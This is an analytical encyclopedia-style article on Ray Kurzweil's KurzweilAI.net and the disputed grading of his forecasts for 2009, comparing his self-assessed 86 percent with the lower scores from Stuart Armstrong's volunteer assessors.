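# KurzweilAI.net and Ray Kurzweil's Record of His Own Forecasts

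## What KurzweilAI.net was and what it published

KurzweilAI.net is a website that the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil opened in February 2001 to publish essays and news about the future of technology. It continues as the Kurzweil Library. Besides technology news, the site has carried Kurzweil's essays, his answers to critics and summaries of press coverage about him. In October 2010 it added a report in which he graded his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 86 percent of them as correct or essentially correct. Because Kurzweil made, published and graded the forecasts, assessing their accuracy requires examining how the site presented them as well as the forecasts themselves.

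Kurzweil first made his name with machines that read and speak. In its biography *Ray Kurzweil*, his publisher, Penguin Random House, credits him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, the first software to recognize printed text in any font, and the first commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition software. It also credits him with "a thirty-five-year track record of accurate predictions."

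That record rests mainly on three books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) made forecasts for the 1990s and early 2000s. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) supplied most of the forecasts that people have since graded. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argued that humans and machines will merge during this century. The 1999 book sorts its forecasts by target year, using 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Those for 2009 alone cover hardware, education, disability, business, politics, the arts, warfare, medicine and other subjects. The book also follows subjects from year to year, predicting, for example, that computers would be tablet-sized or smaller in 2009, largely invisible in 2019, and in direct contact with the nervous system by 2029.

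### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on a thesis he calls the law of accelerating returns. He proposed it in the 1999 book and expanded it in an essay for the site, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology speeds up because engineers use the products of one stage to build the next. In his view, people also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, which speeds it up again. He argued that people nonetheless expect the future to arrive at the pace they have lately seen, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

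Any single method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply and then leveling off, after which another method takes over. Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by how much calculation $1,000 would buy, and found growth continuing through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

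In ordinary exponential growth the doubling time stays fixed. Kurzweil found it shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and to one year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth. The curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century data shows how much the difference matters:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

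| Period | Growth if the pace of 1900–1950 had held | Growth on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 116,000-fold | 116,000-fold |
| 1950–2000 | 116,000-fold | 2.2 billion-fold |
| 2000–2050 | 116,000-fold | 160 million billion-fold |

On this curve the doubling time is about four years in 1900, a little over a year in 2000 and eight months in 2050.

The essay includes a short mathematical model of why this should happen. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help people design the next ones. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get more than that, he adds the money spent on computers, N, which grows exponentially on its own account, and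 lets knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. The solution is

W(t) = W₀ × exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

where r is the growth rate of spending and k is the rate at which knowledge would grow if spending stayed at its starting level. One exponential sits inside another, so the assumptions do deliver double exponential growth. The formula printed in the essay is a different one, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Multiply out its exponents and time appears only as t², which outruns an exponential but falls well short of a double one. This looks like a slip in the algebra, and it does little harm, because the fitted curve does not depend on it. The more serious weakness is that exponential spending goes into the model as an assumption. Nothing in the mathematics obliges buyers to keep it up.

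Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He extended the curve and expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. For the years from 2000 on, he counted the kind of calculations neural networks need, which he estimated were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He also wrote that hardware would not be enough without the software of intelligence, and he thought the best way to find that software was to copy the brain's methods.

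The essay's boldest numerical claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil bases this on his claim that the rate of "paradigm shifts," or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times and so on, the ten decades add up to 20,460 years. If the rate instead doubles smoothly from its 2001 level, the total is closer to 15,000. The claim is harder to check than one about the price or speed of computers, because the number of paradigm shifts in a century depends on who draws up the list.

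The S-curves also make the law hard to disprove. If transistors stop shrinking, one curve has ended, as the theory predicts. The law would be in doubt only if no successor technology arrived for a long time and the overall price of computing stopped falling on schedule.

### From Ramona to the Kurzweil Library

Kurzweil unveiled the site on February 22, 2001 at the TED11 conference in Monterey, California. The launch press release, Kurzweil AI Network's *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), gives its full name as the Kurzweil Accelerating Intelligence Network and its intended readers as "the educated lay public." An animated hostess called Ramona answered typed questions aloud, with lip-synching and facial expressions. A visual map beside her showed how the site's topics were connected. The site was partly a demonstration of one of Kurzweil's own forecasts.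 He described Ramona as an early example of the virtual personalities that, within several years, people would talk to on websites and over the phone to make reservations and buy things.

KurzweilAI.net opened with a summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, which was published four years later, and a continuing debate between Kurzweil and Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in *Wired* that scientists should give up some dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil opposed this, but he noted in a 2001 essay that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technologies were feasible.

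By late 2012 the site looked like an online magazine. Its home page, preserved as *Breaking news* (2012), carried news, blog posts by a range of writers and "Ask Ray," a feature in which Kurzweil answered readers' letters. *About The Author*, a page on the website for one of his books, advertised a daily or weekly newsletter called Kurzweil Accelerating Intelligence. The name later changed again, and The Forge, an Australian defence website, lists the publication as Kurzweil Network, a "small format digest."

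KurzweilAI.net is now called the Kurzweil Library. Its *about + contact* (2025) page lists Kurzweil as publisher and gives the site's purpose as "tracking the acceleration of intelligence." Separate collections hold his books, writings, inventions and press. The writings collection separates essays from columns, reviews and dialogues. The press collection, which includes the *clippings* page, covers print, broadcasts and stage appearances. Some of the press is irreverent; *Kurzweil’s law* (November 2001) opens by crediting him with an eye for coming trends and a habit of announcing them "through a megaphone."

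### What the news was for

The site's editors posted news daily, and at the end of each of the first two years they explained what they thought it meant. For 2001, KurzweilAI (2002) picked the most important of 724 stories and wrote that they "serve to document the key breakthroughs for 2001 in continued exponential growth." In that sentence, the editors take the growth as given and use the stories to illustrate it.

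Kurzweil and Angelica (2003) made the argument openly in the following year's review, *Top KurzweilAI.net News of 2002*. Technology shares had collapsed and investment had dried up, and audiences at Kurzweil's lectures kept asking whether the slump had hurt his law. Kurzweil and Angelica replied that it was "alive and well." They saw no effect from either the boom or the bust, citing the "depth and diversity" of the year's news as evidence. They wrote that they had posted 823 stories despite setting a high bar.

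This may well have been right for prices and speeds, because they can be measured in bad years as well as good ones. The number of news stories is much weaker evidence. Editors who look for breakthroughs will find them in any year, and how many they post depends mostly on how many they have time to write up. If all 724 stories of 2001 came after the February launch, the site posted no more stories per day in 2002 than it had in 2001. To test for acceleration, the editors would have needed to report every year on a fixed list of technologies, including those in which nothing had happened.

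The 2002 review also tied the news to Kurzweil's forecasts. In the 1990 book he had predicted that intelligent software would come to dominate warfare. The review compared this prediction with the share of "smart" munitions: about five percent in the Gulf War of 1991, a majority in Afghanistan, and an estimated 95 percent in an Iraq war that had not yet begun. The fastest supercomputer of 2002 performed about 3.6 × 10^13 operations a second, far below Kurzweil's estimate of about 10^16 for a human brain. But Kurzweil and Angelica reasoned that models based on how brain regions actually work might need a thousand times less computation, and concluded that "we have already achieved human brain capacity." That conclusion depended mostly on lowering the estimate of the computation required.

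The same review included points less convenient for Kurzweil's argument. He conceded that software improves more slowly than hardware, with productivity doubling in about five years rather than one. He also reported a warning from Andy Grove, the chairman of Intel, that heat from leaking current would limit the growth described by Moore's law and that the industry would need other solutions within a decade. The next paragraph introduced three-dimensional chips, treating the limit as the point where the next S-curve would begin.

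The everyday items show very little of this. The fifteen news stories on the home page of December 2012 include reports on a possible planet around the star Tau Ceti, a stretchable power source, a urine test for cancer, a more efficient kind of computer memory and the benefits of exercise for the elderly. Only one is about Kurzweil, announcing his new job at Google. None of the headlines or opening lines mentions his forecasts or the law. Several stories are cautiously worded, such as the planet story, which has a question mark in its headline and the words "if the planets are in fact there" in its text.

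Later pages are similar. One list in the Kurzweil Library's *stories on progress*, from about 2015, ranges from a quantum computing result at IBM to 3D-printed airway splints for babies. Another, from March 2016, includes the Go program AlphaGo's win in the first game of its match against a top player, a new cataract treatment, and a robot skin that glows. The wording tends to be enthusiastic ("dramatic," "radically"). In the library's most recent selection, two of the seven news headlines begin with "breakthrough," and the same page advertises Kurzweil's latest book. Still, someone who read only one of these stories would not guess that the site had a thesis.

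The site's thesis therefore lies in its selection of stories and the commentary around them. The three lists from 2012, 2015 and 2016 contain 35 headlines, and none of them reports an abandoned project, a failed trial or a missed date. Other science digests might look similar, since laboratories seldom announce what did not work. The bad news in the lists was mostly about technology working too well or being used by the wrong people. Examples are hospitals exposed to cyberattack in 2012 and, in a 2018 list that includes the Kurzweil Library's *Ingestible capsule uses light-emitting bacteria to monitor gastrointestinal health*, the question of what criminals might do with drones. The lack of reported failures hardly matters to a general reader, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to judge forecasts with dates attached, who needs to know about delays.

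In an essay he chose for an anniversary set, Kurzweil (2020, *celebrating*) attributed a shift in public opinion to "the onslaught of stories and news developments that document and support this vision."

### Replies to critics

Kurzweil often answered his critics, and KurzweilAI.net kept his replies. In September 2003 the editors of *Scientific American* doubted his vision of merging brains with machines and thought the proper aim was to correct neural defects and make modest improvements. In *Planning A Head*, Kurzweil (2003) replied that the two sides were mainly looking at different time frames. He put a generation of technology at five to eight years, so three decades at a constant pace would bring about four to six generations. He expected a dozen, because he thought the pace was doubling every decade. The calculation is sound if the pace does double, but the only independent support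 for this in the letter was the improving resolution of brain scanners.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve has no special point on it, so the Singularity always seems to lie just ahead. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the curve is smooth and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event," but argued that the same rate of growth has larger effects later on. He gave the example of the early internet, whose growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 was noticed by a few thousand scientists, while the same three doublings from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. This is a fair answer to Kelly, but it makes the forecast hard to mark right or wrong, because the transformation has no definite starting point.

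Kelly had also cited a chart in which the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's own plots of accelerating change. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because both axes of the plot were logarithmic. He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if time is on a linear scale and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only if some technology exists to carry the growth further. The second condition is stricter than the law sounds in the 2001 essay, because it makes each extrapolation depend on an engineering judgment about what comes next.

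In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the claim that computers would soon surpass human intelligence. The press collection has the opening of Kurzweil's rebuttal, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), in which he complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay.

Other contributors also took up the defense. In autumn 2012, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that the search for artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The site reported the remark and then asked Ben Goertzel, a researcher in that field, to respond. It published disagreement among people who shared the general outlook without seeking a rebuttal. That same autumn, the writer R.U. Sirius argued in "Steal This Singularity," a post on the site's blog, that neither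 big capital nor authoritarian government should dominate the transhuman future.

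## How Kurzweil graded his forecasts for 2009

Kurzweil published a score for his forecasts after critics had begun to list the ones that failed. In *Newsweek* in 2009, Daniel Lyons listed several from the 1999 book that seemed likely to miss their date. They included a trillion-dollar American company, self-driving cars on specially equipped highways, and a supercomputer running at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second. On the supercomputer, Kurzweil answered that Google's computers together amounted to one of that size. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, a sympathetic blogger who ran the website Accelerating Future, listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong.

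Kurzweil's letter in reply contained his first overall score. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, quoted the letter in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil objected that Anissimov had singled out seven of the book's 108 forecasts. By his count, 89 of the 108 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 were "essentially correct," meaning they would come true within a few years. Three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong. The objection is fair, since a list of failures does not show how often a forecaster fails. Kurzweil promised to analyze every forecast.

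When he delivered it, the number of forecasts had changed. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 of them.

| Grade | Letter to Anissimov | 2010 report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong or about ten years off | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Share correct | 82% | 78% |
| Share correct or essentially correct | 94% | 86% |

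Kurzweil does not mention the earlier count in the report or explain why the total grew by 39. The new count lowered his score, so he is unlikely to have made it to flatter himself. Most of the drop comes from the forecasts he graded partially correct, which rose from three to 17. He did not publish the list of 108 with the letter, so readers cannot tell whether he found more forecasts, divided the old ones more finely or changed his mind about some of them.

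### How the report works

In most of the report, Kurzweil quotes a forecast, grades it and defends the grade in a discussion that runs from a few lines to several pages, with links to news stories, market research and company websites. He also reviews forecasts from his 1990 and 2005 books and from articles he wrote for *Library Journal*, but the 86 percent figure covers only the 147 forecasts from the 1999 book.

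The individual grades add up to the totals he states. He marked 18 of 20 forecasts correct in both communication and the arts, but only 12 of 19 in business and economics and four of seven in warfare. These are the three he marked wrong:

- People create most text by speaking.
- Intelligent roads take over the driving on long trips. Kurzweil put this one about ten years off.
- A company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" passes a trillion dollars in market value. He meant Microsoft, which was worth about a quarter of that in 2010.

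On the last of these, he joked that PetroChina, which was briefly worth a trillion dollars in 2007, could count because Beijing is west of the Mississippi if one keeps going. He still marked the forecast wrong because he had been thinking of American companies.

The forecast about speech appears twice in the report with different grades. In the chapter on computers, Kurzweil gave partial credit to the claim that dictation software produces most text while keyboards remain in use. In the chapter on education, he marked nearly the same claim wrong. The first version also includes the claim that the software is more accurate than human transcriptionists, which might justify some credit. But the second version is also partly true, since keyboards still exist, and Kurzweil gave it no credit.

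Many entries have several parts, and the score depends on how Kurzweil divided them. The book predicted that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. Kurzweil split this into two forecasts and graded one partially correct and the other correct. But he kept a long passage about intelligent assistants as a single forecast, which covers speech recognition, problem solving, animated personalities, their role as a main way of using information services and a poll on whether users prefer female ones. He also counted some claims more than once. Three of his correct grades are for saying that virtual reality would still lack a convincing sense of touch. The 147 forecasts are therefore not all separate tests, and someone who divided the same pages differently could get a different percentage.

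Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were about products that his own companies later made. He graded four consecutive forecasts in the chapter on disabilities as correct largely because of the K-NFB Reader Mobile, a cell phone-based reading machine for the blind that one of his companies introduced in 2008. He is open about the connection. Such forecasts are correct, but they are weaker evidence that he can foresee what other people will do.

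The report also relies on evidence from after the forecasts' deadline, the end of 2009. It is dated October 2010, but the posted file must be a later revision. The file cites a Samsung memory product announced that December and the level of the Dow Jones index on December 16, and it gives Facebook more than 800 million users, a figure the company did not reach until 2011. Kurzweil marked as correct the forecast that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, though he concedes in the discussion that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calling. One of his main examples is Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010.

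### Four of the grades

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry," and he graded this correct. He argued that phones and music players are effectively personal computers, and that people now carry them in shirt pockets and on belts. His examples of computers embedded in clothing include a line of jackets, vests and pants with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing. His better examples include a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole and health monitors woven into underwear. He also cited an estimate that 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. Later in the report, when grading a similar forecast from the 2005 book, he added that about 25 million of these, or five percent, were in clothing, which is the more relevant number for that part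 of the forecast.

The book also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by a small local network, or "body LAN." Kurzweil graded this essentially correct. He gave the example of someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a wireless headset in their pockets and a computer and printer in front of them. Since each device contains one or more computers, he put the total "close to a dozen." He expected it to pass a dozen soon because new chips had two, four or eight processing cores, and he counted each core as a computer. By that method, an eight-core phone and a four-core laptop count as a dozen computers, which is surely not what a reader in 1999 would have pictured. He wrote little about the network, beyond noting that Bluetooth and Wi-Fi can link such devices.

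The grade for three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, is harder to judge. Kurzweil had forecast that such chips would be "commonly used" and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way, and he marked this correct. A few lines later he cites a prediction that chips joined by vertical connections called through-silicon vias would make up six percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. That figure excludes other stacked chips, which already existed, so it does not contradict his grade. He does not give the share of all chips that were stacked in 2009. In his letter to Anissimov he had written that "many if not most" semiconductors were three-dimensional. The report makes a much narrower claim, covering only most of those made for image sensors and for MEMS, which are microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors. Rennie, citing a market survey from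 2008, described three-dimensional chips as a niche product.

Translating telephones let two people talk while each hears the other in their own language. The book said that people would commonly use them "for many language pairs." Kurzweil acknowledged that none were on sale as of June 2009, but pointed out that translation apps had become popular by December. His leading example, Jibbigo, launched in October 2009 with Spanish and English and added other languages in 2010. The technology arrived just in time, but it is doubtful whether people commonly used it for many languages within its first three months. Kurzweil conceded that "common" was arguable and graded the forecast essentially correct. In the chapter on disabilities, however, he marked a forecast about real-time translation correct, explaining that it "refers to a 'translating telephone'" and citing the same app.

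### Whether late counts as right

The 12 essentially correct forecasts add eight percentage points to the score. Kurzweil defends counting them partly by arguing that the 1999 book made its forecasts by decade, so 2009 stood for a period rather than a single year. He treated the 2005 book's forecasts for 2010 the same way, writing that one that came true in 2011, 2012 or even 2013 would still be essentially correct. He also argued that an error of a few years is too small to matter in his dispute with his critics, who, as he describes them, say that he is off by decades or centuries, or that his predictions will never come true.

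One of Kurzweil's main examples is his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer, which a critic had called "wildly, laughably wrong." Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a machine of that speed, Sequoia, which would begin operation in 2012. The fastest computer he cites as running at the forecast's deadline, IBM's Roadrunner, managed a little over one petaflop, about a twentieth of what he had predicted. Kurzweil measures his errors in time, which can make a very large shortfall look modest. A twentyfold shortfall is between four and five doublings, so if speed doubles every year, it takes a little over four years to make up.

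Kurzweil was less careful in grading a related forecast, which he marked correct. He had predicted in the book that spare capacity on computers connected to the internet would form virtual supercomputers matching his estimate for the human brain, also 20 petaflops. The largest such project he cites, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of the target. He also cites an analyst's estimate that Google had between 20 and 100 petaflops, but Google's own servers are not spare capacity on other people's machines.

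His other example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an artificial character who shares the name Ramona with the site's hostess fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but asks "whose vision of the future can we say was correct?" He answers that it would be his own, because Kapor's position implies a delay of centuries, if a computer ever passes.

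This argument works well for the Turing test. If one person expects machines to match human conversation within a lifetime and another expects it to take centuries, the first is still clearly closer if it happens four years late. The argument works less well for the 12 forecasts it is supposed to support. These include student computers weighing under a pound, more than a hundred computers in the average household, and most purchases of books and music involving no physical object. Kurzweil cites nobody who thought these were centuries away, and it is hard to imagine that anyone did. Two of the 12 say that computer security is the primary focus of the U.S. Department of Defense and that humans are generally far from the scene of battle. Neither is really about a technology arriving late, and he gives no date by which either would become fully true.

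The argument is also hard to reconcile with his reason for forecasting. Kurzweil explains that he began studying trends about 30 years earlier because he realized that an inventor's success depends on timing. Most inventions fail, he writes, because they arrive too early or too late, and he still considers timing his own projects the main use of his law of accelerating returns. For that purpose, a three-year delay can determine whether a company survives. Rennie made the same point about anyone who had planned a business around automated driving or widespread speech translation.

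A ten-year forecast that comes true within three years of its date can still be useful, especially to someone choosing what to research rather than when to launch a product. But it helps to know the margin beforehand, and the 1999 book specifies a single year with the words "It is now 2009." Kurzweil also graded forecasts as essentially correct when he expected them to come true shortly, so he was counting new predictions as successes. By his own assessment, 78 percent of the forecasts had come true by the deadline.

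### Rennie, Knapp and the replies

Rennie wrote his critique before seeing the full report. He acknowledged that Kurzweil "got a lot right" and was very good on trends. His main complaint was that many of the forecasts had so many loopholes that they could hardly fail. For example, Kurzweil said at the TED conference in February 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. This was false if taken literally. Kurzweil's defenders could say he meant that phones and tablets would take over the work of computers. That reading makes the forecast true, but it gave the audience little new information, because IEEE Spectrum pointed out that such devices were already popular when he spoke. The BlackBerry smartphone had come out in 2002.

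The 2010 report supports much of this. When a forecast said that something "is used," Kurzweil often treated its existence as enough. He marked it correct that computer databases would hold lifetime patient records, citing a survey in which 38 percent of physicians used full or partial electronic records, and noted that the forecast did not say this would be common. Close reading sometimes counted against him, as when he gave only partial credit to a forecast that doctors would "almost always" make diagnoses with the help of expert systems, because "almost always" was too strong. But he did not read every forecast this closely. For one about computers in clothing, he argued that a reasonable interpretation should prevail over the usual meaning of "personal computer." Rennie had noticed the same inconsistency in the letter to Anissimov, where Kurzweil complained of "myopic" interpretations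 while defending other forecasts on their precise wording.

Rennie also doubted that the best-known successes were original. Admirers credit the 1990 book with foreseeing the rise of the internet. But France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and by 1987 people were using nearly three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. In the United States, about 750,000 people subscribed to similar services that year. Rennie accepted that this did not make the forecast wrong, but it does affect how much credit the forecast deserves. Kurzweil's score of 86 percent also means little without a baseline, and he did not say how an ordinary informed person would have scored on the same questions.

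Kurzweil began his reply to Rennie with a long objection to the word "foolproof." He had reason to object, but the magazine admitted in a note of December 30, 2010 that an editor had inserted the word after Rennie reviewed the text. The argument about loopholes doesn't depend on it.

In his 2010 report, Kurzweil accuses some critics of picking out his failures, misreading what he wrote or not knowing what was already on the market. He says one commentator listed three accurate forecasts and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. Kurzweil was sometimes right that critics didn't know what was on sale. When one marked as false his forecast that some displays would project images directly onto the eye, he could name companies that made such displays and army units that had used them.

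The dispute resumed in March 2012, when Alex Knapp argued in *Forbes* that the forecasts for 2009 had been mostly inaccurate. One of Knapp's examples was the claim that speech recognition would produce most text. Kurzweil defended his record in a reply that *Forbes* published, but he had already conceded in the 2010 report that most text was not created by speaking and probably would not be for several years.

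### The updated graphs

Kurzweil suggests that his "most important predictions" are the graphs of exponential trends in the 2005 book, which are not among the 147. Each graph implies that its trend will continue, so he extended the graphs to 2008 and reported that the trends were "right on track."

In some respects this is a better test than the graded list. The graphs plot quantities, so there is less room to argue about what "common" means, and the new data came in after he had drawn the curves. His graph of computing, for instance, had stopped at 2002. If the cost of computing had stopped falling after that, the updated graph would have shown it.

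But six more years of data on a handful of machines cannot confirm Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because the expected difference is too small to detect. On the curve he published in 2001, $1,000 should buy about 39 times as much computing in 2008 as in 2002. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2002 level, it would buy about 34 times as much.

The scale of the graph also makes deviations hard to see. Kurzweil's curve for the twentieth century rises through more than 14 powers of ten, so a machine at half the predicted speed appears only about two percent of the graph's height too low. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after 2002 rather than every year, it would have fallen short by a factor of eight by 2008, but the last point would be only about six percent of the graph's height too low. Calculating the growth rate for the recent years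 alone is a better way to check whether a trend slowed down.

The graphs also do not show which products people will buy or how they will use them. The forecast closest to the graphs, that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second, did well. Kurzweil showed that such a machine could be built in 2009 with a graphics card costing around $500, at least counting the card's peak speed. Intelligent roads needed much more than cheap chips, including someone to install sensors in the highways. Dictation software improved as computers got faster, and Kurzweil reported 99.5 percent accuracy with a program he had trained for ten minutes, but most people kept typing.

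## How independent assessors graded the same forecasts

Early critics had mostly listed forecasts that seemed to have failed, which left the critics open to Kurzweil's charge of selection bias. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoided this problem in 2012 by choosing forecasts at random. He counted 63 paragraphs of forecasts in the 1999 book's chapter on 2009, drew ten, and graded them before reading Kurzweil's own grades.

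Armstrong judged each paragraph as written. He gave no credit for near misses, arguing that a published forecast is a form of communication and that any ambiguity is the forecaster's fault. He did not mark forecasts down for seeming obvious, because many things seem obvious in hindsight. He was more lenient about dates, accepting anything that had happened by the end of 2011, because he felt that the book had forced many forecasts into a ten-year format.

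| Forecast for 2009 | Armstrong's grade |
|---|---|
| Cables between computer components are disappearing | Weakly true |
| Dictation software produces most text | False |
| Spoken-language interfaces are ubiquitous | Weakly true |
| Computers play a central role in education | True |
| Students have tablets weighing under a pound and use them mainly by voice and stylus | Weakly false |
| Blind people have palm-sized reading machines | True |
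| "Walking machines" let paraplegics climb stairs | True, but late |
| Intelligent roads do the driving on long trips | False |
| The underclass is stable in size and politically neutralized | Unclassifiable |
| Virtual experience software is a leading form of entertainment | Weakly false |

Five forecasts were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and one was unclassifiable. The forecast of walking machines counted only because of the two extra years. The forecast of spoken interfaces may also have depended on them, since Armstrong credited it largely because of the voice assistant Siri, which Kurzweil says came out in February 2010.

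Some readers thought Armstrong had been too generous. One checked the five kinds of device mentioned in the forecast about cables and found that wireless versions were clearly ahead only for microphones. Another, who required every part of a paragraph to be true, scored the same ten forecasts at 10 to 20 percent.

Armstrong also calculated how much a sample of ten could reveal about the other forecasts. He assumed that each of Kurzweil's forecasts had the same unknown probability p of coming true, and that before grading, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. He treated the unclassifiable paragraph as equally likely to be true or false. After grading, the probability of each value of p is then proportional to

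p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴

The mean of this distribution is just under 55 percent. Kurzweil's 86 percent is at its 99th percentile, so on these assumptions there is about a one percent chance that his true rate is that high. When Armstrong changed the two most doubtful grades in Kurzweil's favor, 86 percent was still at the 94th percentile. The calculation allows for an unlucky sample, but not for mistakes in Armstrong's judgment.

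### The 2013 exercise

To rely less on one person's judgment, Armstrong recruited volunteers through Less Wrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and a Reddit forum on futurology. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them did. This time he divided the chapter into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list of them in a different random order. The volunteers worked down their lists and graded each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Armstrong reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

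Armstrong published the instructions in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Assessors were to imagine reading the forecasts in 1999. A forecast counted only if someone who believed it then could have profited from it. Assessors had to decide what vague words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, without giving ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong gave the example of "Two mighty towers will fall," which seems to predict the attacks of September 11 only to people who already know about them. Trivial forecasts still received full credit. The deadline was again the end of 2011.

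The nine volunteers made 531 assessments. They marked 146 statements true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and could not decide in 58 cases. Armstrong gives the totals as 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, although the first figure is closer to 43 percent. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments. Averaging the nine volunteers' individual scores, which gives each volunteer equal weight, changed the figures by only about a percentage point.

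Malo Bourgon organized a separate assessment on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for their work. About five people made 204 assessments. They graded more harshly, judging predictions true or weakly true in 30 percent of assessments and false or weakly false in 57 percent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, considered this result less rigorous because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomized.

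The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to grade, but this probably did not affect the total much, because they covered all but one of the 172. The instructions may have mattered more. Armstrong had told his nine volunteers to grade only the exact statement, not the ones around it, but he left this out of the Youtopia instructions, so some people there may have marked a correct detail false because the forecast it belonged to had failed. With so few assessors, Youtopia may also have happened to attract strict ones.

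The 2014 paper uses the nine volunteers' figure of 42 percent and calls it "impressive." Armstrong and his co-authors argue that many of the forecasts were quite specific and that some failed for that reason. They also acknowledge that it is very hard to tell afterwards how obvious a forecast was.

### How to count a forecast

The four attempts to count the forecasts in the chapter produced four different totals.

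| Total | Who counted | What counted as one forecast | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | Armstrong, 2012 | A paragraph | Half of a sample of ten |
| 108 | Kurzweil, letter to Anissimov | Not stated | 94% |
| 147 | Kurzweil, 2010 report | A sentence or a longer passage | 86% |
| 172 | Armstrong, 2013 | A single statement | 42% (nine volunteers), 30% (Youtopia) |

The different totals explain only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers. Even if the list of 172 were Kurzweil's 147 forecasts plus 25 false ones, his 127 successes would still give him 74 percent. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether the same claims came true.

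Still, some passages' scores depend heavily on how they are divided into forecasts. After the forecast about intelligent roads, the 1999 book added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One of the volunteers marked the forecast about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. Counting the prediction of little change on local roads as a separate forecast raises the passage's score from zero out of one to one out of two.

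Readers of the results disagreed about which method was right. One argued that "A, though B" contains two claims that should be graded separately. Another replied that the second claim adds almost no information, because anyone who expects intelligent roads mainly on long routes already expects local roads to be ordinary. A third suggestion was to grade the two together but give them double weight, since getting both right is harder than getting either one right alone.

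Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also lower its score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, a grader who separates them records four failures instead of one. The 2013 instructions allowed this because assessors had to mark a detail false if the event it described had never happened.

The method becomes unfair when a grader splits the successes but not the failures. One reader suspected that Kurzweil might have done this. The 2010 report's chapter on business may contain an example. Kurzweil gave three consecutive correct grades for shopping online for digital media, buying it and renting it, but kept the long passage about intelligent assistants as a single item and graded it partially correct. This may not have been deliberate, and two examples are not enough to establish a pattern.

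Grading statements together can also hide errors. Rennie observed in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil often attached a doubtful claim to one that was clearly right. For example, the forecast about computers in clothing and jewelry shares a sentence and a single grade with the safe claim that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes.

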